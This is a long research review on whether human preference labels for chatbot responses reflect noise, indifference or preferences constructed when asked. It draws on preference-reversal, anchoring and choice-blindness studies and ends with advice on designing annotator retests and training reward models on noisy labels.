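Slow answers were still linked to flips after controlling for the estimated difference in value. A slow answer is therefore some evidence that a person might flip, even if they have answered only once.

The warning is less useful for comparing people. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students who changed their answers to a hard question generally took no longer than those who didn't. It may also be less useful for long texts. Konovalov and Krajbich studied decisions that took a few seconds, and they caution that a long response time can also indicate careful thought. An annotator who spends four minutes on two chatbot responses may be struggling to choose between them, or may just be reading them carefully.

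### Can response times reveal the preference behind noisy choices?

A man who picks A 60 times out of 100 may still value B more on average. If A seems better to him by 1 unit on those 60 occasions, and B seems better by 3 units on the other 40, he values B more by an average of 0.6 units. Choices can't rule this out without an assumption about the shape of the noise, and economists usually assume that it is symmetric.

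Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can replace that assumption. If B seems better by a wide margin whenever he picks it, those choices should be fast. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices made within t seconds. He values A at least as much as B on average if:

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) for every t

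A must have been chosen at least as often as B by every possible deadline. If he made 20 of his 100 choices within two seconds and 15 of those were for B, the test is inconclusive, even though he chose A more often overall.

The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero, that larger momentary differences in value always produce faster choices, and that each option has a value. If a person chooses each option half the time, with the same distribution of response times for both, the result implies that the options are worth the same. But someone who can't rank the options could produce the same data, so the method can't distinguish indifference from an inability to rank.

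The approach has predicted choices well, although the assumption of symmetric noise was added back. If someone chooses C over A slowly and C over B quickly, A is probably closer to C in value, so they should prefer A to B. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, used this reasoning to predict choices between lotteries that they had left out of the analysis. The predictions were right 76% of the time in one dataset and 72% in another, while none of the standard methods exceeded 60%. However, the method needs many repetitions of the same choice, and annotators rarely see a pair even twice.

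### What forced choice hides

A forced choice records a preference whether or not the person has one. In *Ranges of Randomization*, people also answered ordinary versions of the questions, in which they had to pick one option in every row. On average, they switched near the middle of the range of sums over which they had wanted to randomise. An economist who saw only the forced answers would see a single precise-looking value and no sign of a range several dollars wide. A preference label on a pair of chatbot responses similarly hides whether the annotator had a clear preference. Adding a tie button helps, but it groups equally good responses with ones the annotator can't rank.

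Even when people are forced to choose, the pairs on which their answers flip can help show whether they are indifferent. Indifferent people should flip about half the time on some pairs and almost never on others, while attention lapses at a constant rate should make flips equally common on every pair. The lottery experiment clearly fits indifference better. When the repeats were far apart, a student's two answers to the same question matched about 87% of the time across all ten pairs, but only about 70% of the time on the four hard ones. Retest agreement therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the researcher includes.

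The flips should also be concentrated on particular people, because a pair that is a toss-up for one person may be an easy choice for another. In the lottery experiment, this concentration appeared only when the repeats were in a row. In that case, about 88% of students would have changed at least one answer on the hard pairs if all had been equally likely to change, but only 70% did. With repeats far apart, the expected figure was 91% and the actual figure was 90%.

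If flips are concentrated on certain pairs, lapses at a constant rate can't explain them, but other kinds of noise might. On a near-tie, the utility-difference model predicts almost the same choices as indifference does. Improving one of the options would be a more informative test. If an annotator always chooses a response once a factual error in it is corrected, the two responses were probably close. If the annotator agrees that the correction is a real improvement but still switches between the responses, something other than a near-tie is causing the flips.

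## Are preferences constructed at the moment of asking?

On the construction view, people often have no preference to report until a question makes them produce one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), applies this to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery or the environment. People work out these preferences when asked, using shortcuts such as starting from a number in the question and adjusting it, or picking whichever option is better on the most important attribute.

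If people have preferences before they are asked, equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two objects is heavier. Slovic calls this procedure invariance, and his case that preferences are constructed at the moment of asking rests largely on experiments in which people violate it.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

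*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) paired bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Seventy-three percent of the students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

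Indifference doesn't seem to explain this. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether random error could be the whole explanation. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of reporting the wrong preference when choosing, and s the same probability when pricing. The two kinds of reversal should then occur with these probabilities:

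safe bet chosen, long shot priced higher = p(1−r)s + (1−p)r(1−s)

long shot chosen, safe bet priced higher = pr(1−s) + (1−p)(1−r)s

Fitting this model to the students' answers gives p(1−p) = 0.295, which is impossible, since p(1−p) is never more than 0.25. The closest the model can get is p = 0.5, and then both kinds of reversal should be equally common. They were far from equal in all three of the experiments:

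| Experiment | Safe bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real payouts | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The likely reason is that people setting a price start from the obvious number, the amount to win, and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, while a choice has no such starting point. In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs, differences in the possible loss strongly predicted which bet students chose but not how they priced the bets. Differences in the possible win predicted the prices but not the choices.

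In 1979, two economists set out to discredit these results. Slovic reports that the reversals persisted even though the economists, Grether and Plott, offered special incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the experiment in case people behaved oddly around psychologists.

A better objection is that people who know a bet's value only roughly have more room to overprice the long shot than the safe bet, even if their preferences are stable. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Loomes and Pogrebna avoided this problem by working out values from repeated choices. They asked 101 people to choose between a certain sum and a bet, which was either a 70% chance of £15 or a 30% chance of £40. The certain sums ran from £4 to £12, and each choice came up four times. Someone who took a bet 16 of the 36 times it was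 offered, for example, valued it at about £7.50.

The reversals largely disappeared when people's values were inferred from their choices. Only 10 of the 101 people clearly preferred one bet in direct choices while their other choices implied a higher value for the other bet. But when the same people stated values directly, the usual reversals were very common. People were fairly regular within each way of asking, yet the two ways gave different rankings. A retest that repeats the original format would not detect this difference, because choices and stated prices would each look reasonably reliable.

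The result also limits the construction thesis. The choices alone were mostly consistent with a stable ranking plus noise, so the distortion in people's answers may come mainly from naming a price. But people also name prices in contingent valuation, and Slovic describes a similar reversal there. When people compared cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

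Even when people are indifferent, their choices may not be random. In another of Slovic's experiments, participants adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equally good, then chose between them in a later session. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason. People who are indifferent between options can therefore still construct a preference when asked, and a small feature of the situation can determine which option they choose.

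### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) use a related idea to explain why survey answers change over time and with small changes to the questionnaire. They assume that people have conflicting thoughts, or considerations, about most political issues, rather than that most people hold opinions as specific as the questions in a typical survey. In their model, people answer with an average of the considerations at the top of their heads.

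Suppose a survey asks a woman whether her town should build a sea wall. Of the considerations she might think of, 60% favour the wall (safer homes, for example) and 40% count against it (the cost, the view). Three come to mind, independently of each other, and she goes with the majority. Her chance of saying yes is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

In two such surveys, she would give the same answer only 54% of the time. Now suppose the previous question was about storm damage, so one of her three considerations is certain to favour the wall. She will say yes unless both of the others count against it, so the probability of a yes is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the previous question was about taxes and one of the three is certain to count against the wall, she will say yes only if both of the others favour it, and the probability falls to 0.6² = 0.36.

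Her answers vary, but knowing the context makes them easier to predict. If half of the surveys ask about storms first and half ask about taxes first, someone who knows which came first can predict her answer correctly 74% of the time, compared with at most 60% for someone who doesn't.

Under this model, people's answers still depend on the considerations they hold, and the woman's stock of considerations could stay the same for years. Context matters most for people who are torn. A neighbour whose considerations are 90% in favour of the wall would say yes 81% of the time even after the question about taxes.

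Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, used an American election survey to test the predictions that framing an issue in a question would change how many people supported a policy and would produce more stable answers than asking without a frame. The frames changed support in two of four issue areas, and there was only modest evidence that they made answers more stable.

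The second result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Asking the woman about storms both times would raise the agreement between her two answers from 54% to 73%, but asking her about taxes both times would leave it at 54%, because that question moves her away from the answer she leans toward. A frame can therefore make some people more consistent and have little effect on others.

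### First answers that stick

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) proposed "coherent arbitrariness", the idea that people's valuations can be arbitrary at first and orderly afterwards. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might really have to buy.

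The digits should have been irrelevant, but students with high numbers offered much more. For the keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered $56. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The starting number influenced how much students would pay overall, but the differences between products remained sensible.

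In a second experiment, students listened to an unpleasant sound. One group was asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another whether they would for 50 cents. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for each of a series of sounds of different lengths. Students in both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, but the arbitrary first price affected their answers across the series, which averaged about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group.

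Stable answers don't prove that a preference existed before the question was asked. In the keyboard experiment, offers correlated with social security digits at about 0.52, so the digits accounted for about 27% of the variance in offers. If the students had remembered their offers and repeated them a month later, the retest correlation would have been 1. Under classical test theory, that 27% would then have counted as true-score variance, even though it came from an arbitrary number.

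Later experiments have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure with common consumer goods and found very little anchoring, and none when people valued lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. So we can't assume that a random number typically moves valuations as much as it did for the keyboard. But if people remember their earlier answers, even a weak anchor can make those answers look more settled than they are.

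### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried to make the reversals disappear, replied in 1996 with the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people already have preferences but may not know them at first. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* explains that, on this view, people's first answers to unfamiliar questions may be impulsive, but their answers become less random and more rational as they learn how the task works and what they want. This takes repetition, feedback on the consequences of their choices, and a belief that those consequences are real. On this view, people answering a one-off survey have not yet discovered their preferences.

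Market experiments provide some support for the view that people have preferences before they are asked. Slovic notes that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the penalties may simply have taught people not to contradict themselves. A trader who has lost money by pricing the long shot too high will lower the price, whether or not the new price is closer to what the bet was worth to them all along. Braga and Starmer (2005) give a related reason for doubt, that some systematic biases persist unless people suffer a loss because of them.

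Repeated valuation questions are a closer test for surveys. Bateman and colleagues (2008) asked people to say yes or no to one price and then to a second, a format in which the first price usually affects the second answer. With repetition, this anchoring faded and the answers moved toward what standard economic theory predicts. They concluded that people were learning their preferences, and rejected both coherent arbitrariness and the idea that a single question is enough. People also made fewer inconsistent choices after 30 repetitions in the experiment by Brown and others, which fits this view, although they may only have been learning how to do the task.

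The New Zealand coastal survey is less favourable. Practice didn't make its respondents more consistent, and they continued to favour options on the left of the screen. The estimated premium for the leftmost position was about $63 a year in the first round, $19 in the second and $31 in the third. If respondents were discovering their preferences, an option's position should have stopped mattering. But the survey gave them no feedback on their choices, so it didn't meet Plott's conditions. Feedback is hard to provide in a survey about erosion, because the consequences may take years to arrive. Group discussion and time to reflect might be a substitute, but Lienhoop and Völker (2016) found no statistically significant increase in how much people adjusted their preferences when they tried this.

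Some of the New Zealand respondents may have had settled preferences from the start. The weights of the 180 people who felt sure of their choices in the first round did not change significantly over the three rounds, after allowing for differences in scale. This result is only suggestive, because a group of that size is less likely to show a significant change than the full 387.

Simonson (2008) offers a different defence of the view that preferences exist before the question is asked. He accepts that context influences what people choose, but argues that they also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they experience the product. A man buying a pillow might pick "medium" because it is between "soft" and "firm", and would have picked "firm" if the shop had also stocked "extra firm". The range affects which pillow he chooses, but not whether a given pillow leaves him with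 a sore neck. Asking him again in the shop would therefore reveal far less about which pillow suits him than letting him sleep on each one.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose and see whether the person notices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident explanations for choices they had not made.

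Wu tried the same thing with chatbot responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses and explained half of their choices on separate pages. Each page was supposed to show only the response the worker had selected, but four of each worker's ten pages showed the other response instead. The workers failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One worker chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

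Wu had AI raters classify the explanations according to which response they described:

| What the worker's explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the worker noticed | 9% |
| The response the worker had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response that had replaced it | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

The result mainly shows that people keep poor track of which response they picked, though Wu treats it as a challenge to the idea that labels reflect stable preferences. The workers saw one response, without its A or B label, and had to explain a choice rather than make one. In a retest they would see both responses again and could reach the same verdict for the same reasons. An annotator who always prefers the shorter response might miss every swap and still repeat every choice a month later. Another might remember every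 choice and catch every swap, but later change their mind.

The explanations also suggest that many workers had not changed their minds. Workers still described the response they had chosen in more than a third of cases, and they clearly adopted the replacement in only a fifth. Nine workers who never objected to a swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed but said nothing. The pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, since the workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

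Other choice blindness studies come closer to showing that preferences are constructed, because they measured what people chose afterwards. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's preferences for faces affected their later choices, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. People may have inferred what they liked from a false record of their preferences. Wu did not have the workers judge the pairs again and leaves retesting to future research.

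### Rating two responses and choosing between them

Inconsistencies similar to preference reversals also appear when people judge chatbot responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately pick the better response in a pair, or call the two equal. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. The rate was similar for GPT-3.5, at 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons.

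These rates sound worse than they are. Bansal and colleagues counted a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement, and random answers would disagree about 67% of the time if all three verdicts were equally likely. People also often disagree when the format stays the same. When a fourth annotator judged the same pairs as three others, agreement with the majority was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Responses that received conflicting verdicts also tended to be closer in quality, as expected if the conflicts came from noise or indifference.

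In some comparisons, annotators gave a higher score to the response with more information but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side. This resembles the result with the bets, where prices depended on the amount to win and choices depended on other features. The evidence comes from reading individual examples, so it doesn't show how much of the 58% is due to this change in criteria.

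Later studies have also found that format affects preferences. Wu cites Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), who found that simple changes to the wording or display shifted annotators' preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to responses and found that AI judges reversed about 35% of their pairwise preferences but only 9% of the verdicts implied by their scores, though this result may not hold for people.

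### What random error cannot produce

Low retest agreement alone doesn't favour construction over noise. Agreement below 50% on a forced choice between two options would be more revealing, because someone whose choice probability stays the same should repeat their answer at least half the time. If the woman with mixed feelings about the sea wall answers once after the question about storms and once after the one about taxes, her answers will match only 40% of the time (0.84 × 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.64). Independent errors around one fixed preference can't explain that, though a change of mind between the two answers could.

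Few contexts are likely to have that strong an effect, so the direction of the changes is usually a better clue. A confusing layout might increase errors and lower agreement, but it should not push most people toward the same option. The reversals in the bets were clearly one-sided, with 42.5% of answers reversing in one direction and 3.1% in the other. For chatbots, the best comparable evidence so far is the lower harm score for the reworded reactor prompt, but that could have other explanations.

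Some changes of context have little or no effect. Swapping the positions of the two options did not make the business students' choices between lotteries less consistent, and it rarely changed the human verdicts in *PARIKSHA*. If those people were constructing their preferences when asked, position had little influence on the preferences they constructed.

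## How should a retest of annotators be designed?

Most retests of annotators measure only the share of answers that people repeat. A better design can also show whether people changed their answers because of error, indifference or the way the researcher asked the question.

### Which pairs to repeat

The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the ones the developer will train on. Existing retests have often used unusual items. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, which probably lowered retest agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used pairs with unusually large differences, which probably raised it.

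A developer who wants to study close pairs can include more of them in the retest, then weight the results by each group's share of the dataset. Suppose close pairs make up 20% of a dataset, and annotators make the same choice again on 55% of these and 80% of the rest. The repeat rate for the whole dataset is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 80% = 75%. A retest that used only close pairs would give 55%.

It also helps to add a few pairs with known answers and leave them out of the main figure. If one response contains a passage of random words, choosing it is almost certainly a lapse. Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave these the highest possible similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. If annotators had to choose between identical responses, their choices would show whether they favour one side of the screen.

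Several annotators should repeat the same pairs if the developer also wants to know why people disagree with each other. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, each annotator's stable tendencies, and changes within a person from one occasion to the next. If each person labels an item only once, a momentary slip looks the same as the person's lasting view of that item.

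### How long to wait

A short gap between test and retest lets people answer from memory, and a long one gives them time to change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues found that earlier studies used gaps from a few minutes to a year, and they chose two weeks for their own retest. Liebe and colleagues describe a British study of knee treatments in which students repeated 86% of their choices both in an immediate retest and in one two weeks later, so memory may not have helped them much. But chatbot responses could be easier to remember than lists of treatment attributes.

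Researchers can randomly assign each repeated pair to return after two or six weeks. Fading memory of the first answers and real changes in preference both lower agreement over time, so if agreement is the same after both gaps, neither is likely to matter much between the second and sixth weeks. If agreement is lower after six weeks, the researchers can't tell which was responsible, but asking annotators after each choice whether they recognise the pair would give a clue. Annotators shouldn't know in the first round that any pairs will return.

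### Changing the order and the wording

Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses in every repeat. If a rating changed, they couldn't tell whether the new order caused the change or the rating would have changed anyway. A better design would keep the original order for a random half of the repeats and reverse it for the rest.

Even then, comparing agreement in the two halves is a surprisingly weak test. Suppose an annotator picks a response with probability a when it is on the left and b when it is on the right. If the first-round order is random, then:

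agreement in the same order − agreement in reversed order = (a − b)²

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, agreement is 60% when the order stays the same and 56% when it is reversed, so a 20-point effect of position produces a gap of only four points. The effect is much easier to see in the share of choices that go to the left-hand response, which is 60% instead of 50%.

The same formula applies to wording, with a and b as the choice probabilities under two versions of the instructions. The gap in agreement also reflects wording effects that push different people in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, so researchers should look at both the gap and the direction of the changes.

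The two versions of the instructions have to mean the same thing. An annotator could reasonably choose the thorough answer when asked "Which response is better?" and the short one when asked "Which response would you rather receive?" A safer change is to list the same criteria in a different order, with accuracy first in one version and tone first in the other. Half of the annotators should start with each version, because otherwise a change caused by practice would look like an effect of wording.

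### What to record besides the choice

Annotators should have a tie option for when neither response is better and a separate "I can't decide" button. Choosing a tie suggests that the annotator sees the responses as nearly equal, while choosing "I can't decide" suggests that they can't rank them. After either answer, researchers can ask which response the annotator would pick if they had to. If these forced choices match on the retest only about half the time, the annotator probably was indifferent. If they match much more often, the annotator had a weak preference that the tie button didn't record.

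Preference strength and confidence need separate questions, because someone can be certain that one response is only slightly better. Software can record response times at no extra cost, and slow choices are somewhat more likely to change, as the lottery experiments showed. Long responses take longer to read, so researchers should compare each recorded time with the same annotator's usual time for texts of that length.

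A retest should also record what each answer changed to. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label the function of each, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The labels matched poorly, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29, but the changes had a pattern that the kappas alone would not show. In one myth, the expert began the same function one step earlier or later 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. This is one person's work, and Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it.

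### What each reading predicts

The table shows what each reading predicts once people have forgotten their first answers. "Flips" are changes from one response to the other.

| Measurement | Noise | Indifference | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over a longer gap | Steady | Steady | Steady, unless the person's circumstances change |
| Pairs with an obvious winner | Some flips if attention lapses | Almost no flips | Almost no flips |
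| Ties, if allowed | Few | Many, on pairs that would otherwise flip | Few |
| Strength of preference on flipped pairs | Usually slight, but any strength after a lapse | Slight | Can be strong |
| Confidence on flipped pairs | Can be high after a lapse | Low | Can be high |
| Response time on flipped pairs | Slow if the options are close | Slow | Not necessarily slow |
| Agreement in reversed order | Unchanged | Unchanged, or lower if people fall back on position | Lower if position affects the judgment |
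| Agreement with equivalent wording | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |

Noise, indifference and preferences constructed during the task can all produce steady agreement over time, so a plain retest can't tell them apart, however long the gap. Measuring preference strength and response time won't fully separate noise from indifference if people make most of their errors on close pairs. Reversing the order of the options doesn't cleanly separate indifference from construction, because position can affect choices even between identical items, as when shoppers favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings.

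Ghafouri and colleagues use repeats over time to detect non-attitudes, rewording to detect constructed preferences, and randomised order to detect satisficing (settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort). The table suggests that repeats do not isolate non-attitudes, because random error and constructed preferences also lower agreement over time. A person with no view might also press the tie button and look indifferent.

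### The smallest design that separates all three

Researchers can use a tie option to distinguish indifference from the other two explanations, and a change in the wording of the instructions to distinguish construction. The smallest useful design therefore has two rounds, a tie option, and two equivalent versions of the instructions. In the second round, a random half of the repeated items keep their original version of the instructions and the rest switch. The researcher shuffles the order of the responses independently each time.

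The three invented groups of annotators from earlier all had a retest agreement of 68%. In this design they would look completely different:

| Annotators | Ties | Agreement on other pairs, same version | Agreement on other pairs, switched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.8 for every pair | Few | 68% | 68% |
| 36% certain, 64% coin tosses | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 36% certain, 64% settled by framing | Few | 100% | 36% |

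Real annotators will show a mixture of ties, wording effects and other inconsistency. Suppose they call 15% of pairs ties, repeat 80% of their other choices when the wording stays the same, and repeat 72% when it changes. The change in wording then accounts for the eight-point gap. The 20% of choices that changed under the same wording could come from errors or from influences the researcher didn't vary, such as the previous item or the annotator's mood. Because untested influences can still matter, finding no gap would rule out an effect only for the wordings tested.

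### A third round to separate error from change

If people's preferences may really be changing, a third round helps. Heise (1969) worked out the three-round correction that came up in the debate about voters' opinions, and Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, derives it step by step. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true scores in rounds 1 and 2, and s₂₃ the correlation between rounds 2 and 3. Error weakens each observed correlation, so:

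r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes the true-score correlations:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃/r₁₃

stability from round 1 to round 3 = s₁₂ × s₂₃ = r₁₃²/(r₁₂ × r₂₃)

Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.6 and r₁₃ is 0.5. Reliability is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72, and stability is 0.25/0.36 = 0.69. For forced choices that split evenly between left and right, correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to 80% and 75% agreement. With a reliability of 0.72, people would have repeated 86% of their choices if their preferences hadn't changed.

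Valera applied Heise's method to 74 adults who took a test on family planning before a training course, just after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, and someone using a simple retest would conclude that the test was poor. Under Heise's method, the test's reliability was 0.98 and the low correlation reflected what people had learned. That reliability seems too high for such a short test, but the course clearly gave people a reason to change their answers.

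The method assumes that reliability is constant, that errors are unrelated, and that a person's preference in round 1 affects round 3 only through round 2. Constant reliability looks doubtful for people still learning the task. Liebe and colleagues describe a Danish study in which arthritis patients' choices matched 76% of the time in the second interview and 87% in the third. A variant by Wiley and Wiley (1970) lets reliability differ between rounds and assumes only that the amount of error stays the same.

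Memory can correlate the errors in different rounds. Suppose nobody's preference changes and the true reliability is 0.5, so all three correlations would be 0.5 without memory. If people remember some answers from one round to the next but none from round 1 to round 3, r₁₂ and r₂₃ might rise to 0.6. Heise's formulas would again give a reliability of 0.72 and a stability of 0.69 from round 1 to round 3, although the true values are 0.5 and 1. Each gap therefore has to be long enough for people to forget their answers.

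The estimates are also imprecise. If r₁₃ were 0.45, reliability would be 0.80 and stability 0.56; at 0.55, they would be 0.65 and 0.84. In one of Valera's examples, with only 30 pupils, the estimated stability was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that sampling error can be very large, especially if stability is low, and that even a small effect of round 1 on round 3 that doesn't go through round 2 can cause a large bias.

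### How many repeats?

To estimate an agreement rate A to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs this many independent repeats:

n = 1.96² × A × (1 − A)/m²

For an agreement rate of 70% and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 323.

Repeats by the same person aren't fully independent, because some people are more consistent than others. With k repeats per person and a within-person correlation of c, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (k − 1) × c. With ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the retest needs about 468 repeats from 47 people. With 50 repeats each, it would need about 1,113 repeats. Recruiting more annotators is therefore better than asking each one for more repeats.

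The correlation of 0.05 is only a guess, but the evidence suggests it is reasonable. In the British study, 22% of students repeated all 12 choices after two weeks. If all students had been equally likely (86%) to repeat each choice, only 16% would have repeated all 12. A correlation of 0.03 to 0.04 would explain the difference. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators were even more alike, with self-agreement between 67.5% and 81.5% over 200 items each, although the range was 20% to 92% in the earlier hate speech experiment.

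Comparing versions of the instructions takes more data. With 468 repeats split in half, a researcher could reliably detect only a gap in agreement of about 12 points or more. By the formula above, the wording would have to move choice probabilities by about 35 points to produce that gap. If the wording pushed most people in the same direction, for example toward the more accurate response, a researcher could detect a shift of nine or ten points with the same data.

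### Are circular preferences a cheaper check?

Amidei's check for circular preferences doesn't require a second round of annotation. Many preference datasets already contain several responses to each prompt, so the check may take almost no extra work.

Counting circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can measure random error, at least in theory. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B and C in that order, and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability p. The chance of a circle is p(1 − p). With p = 0.8, 84% of triplets contain no circle, compared with 75% for random answers. Corrected for chance, that is (84 − 75)/(100 − 75) = 0.36, the same as the kappa from a retest of this annotator.

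However, the estimate is much less precise because random answers pass so often. Matching the precision of a retest would take about two and a half times as many triplets as repeated pairs, and each triplet requires three judgments.

Allowing ties makes random answers easier to spot. Amidei calculates that someone who answers at random, calling a third of all pairs ties, would give a consistent triplet only 48% of the time (13 of 27 patterns). If they called 18% of pairs ties, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the figure would be 60%. Using 48% as the chance baseline would then make this random annotator look slightly consistent.

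The bigger problem is that a check for circular preferences covers only one occasion. An annotator might judge every response on accuracy on Monday and on tone on Thursday. Neither day's answers would be circular, but many choices would change between them. Someone who always picks the longest response would also pass the check. Circular preferences are an easily detected warning sign of careless or confused answers, but their absence doesn't show that a preference will last.

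### What to report

Readers need enough detail to compare one retest with another. A good report of a forced-choice retest might read (with invented numbers): "Of 94 annotators, 47 returned after 14 to 16 days and judged 468 pairs again, half of them in reversed order. They repeated 70% of their choices (95% interval 65% to 75%, kappa 0.40), including 82% of those they had first called 'much better' and 61% of those they had called 'slightly better'." Researchers should also report agreement separately for pairs shown in the original order and in reversed order.

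If the form allows ties, the report should give agreement both with and without them, because the difference can be large and dropping ties removes many of the hardest pairs. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites earlier figures in which different people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without.

These steps are still needed when a group's average preferences are highly reliable. *LLMAdBench* cautions that its reliability figures of about 0.97 don't define a ceiling on human performance.

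### Who comes back, and is it worth the cost?

Only 16 of the 30 people who started Abercrombie and colleagues' first task finished both rounds, and they repeated 74% of their labels. If the other 14 had repeated only 60% of theirs, the figure for all 30 would have been about 68%. The Danish study retained a much larger share of its participants. Of its 178 patients, 81% took part in the second interview and 73% in the third.

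Because consistent people may be more likely to return, researchers should repeat a few pairs for everyone within the first session. Memory will raise agreement on these pairs, but it should do so both for people who later return and for those who don't. If the two groups differ in consistency, researchers can give more weight to returning annotators who resemble those who left. Developers with a regular team of annotators can largely avoid the problem by mixing old pairs into ordinary batches.

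Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label would be expensive and suggest repeating small subsets. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for sessions of about half an hour and gave an average of 9.4 usable judgments each, or about 75 cents per judgment. At that price, 468 repeats would cost roughly $350 before recruitment fees, and probably less, because part of each session was spent collecting participants' memories. Experts judging long technical answers would cost far more.

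Each repeat also takes time that an annotator could spend on a new label. Collecting 468 repeats would add less than 0.5% to the work for a dataset of 100,000 pairs, but more than half for a dataset of 800. For the smaller dataset, a developer might reasonably settle for 100 repeats and a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

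## What should reward modelling do if the labels are noisy?

The developer can train the reward model as usual if annotators make only the errors that the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for, which are more common on close pairs. Under the formula, about 5% of labels favour the worse response if the two scores differ by 3, and about 0.25% if they differ by 6. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, likewise assume that annotators find it harder to tell two responses apart when their quality is similar.

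The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for lapses, such as clicking the wrong button, that are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. For each label, training adds a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the label's probability under the model. When the gap between the two responses' rewards is 6, the penalty is about 0.002 for a correct label and 6 for a wrong one, as much as for 2,400 correct ones. Training therefore shrinks the gap to reduce these large penalties. If annotators slip on 5% of even the most obvious pairs, the fitted gap will be at most ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, however much better one of the responses is.

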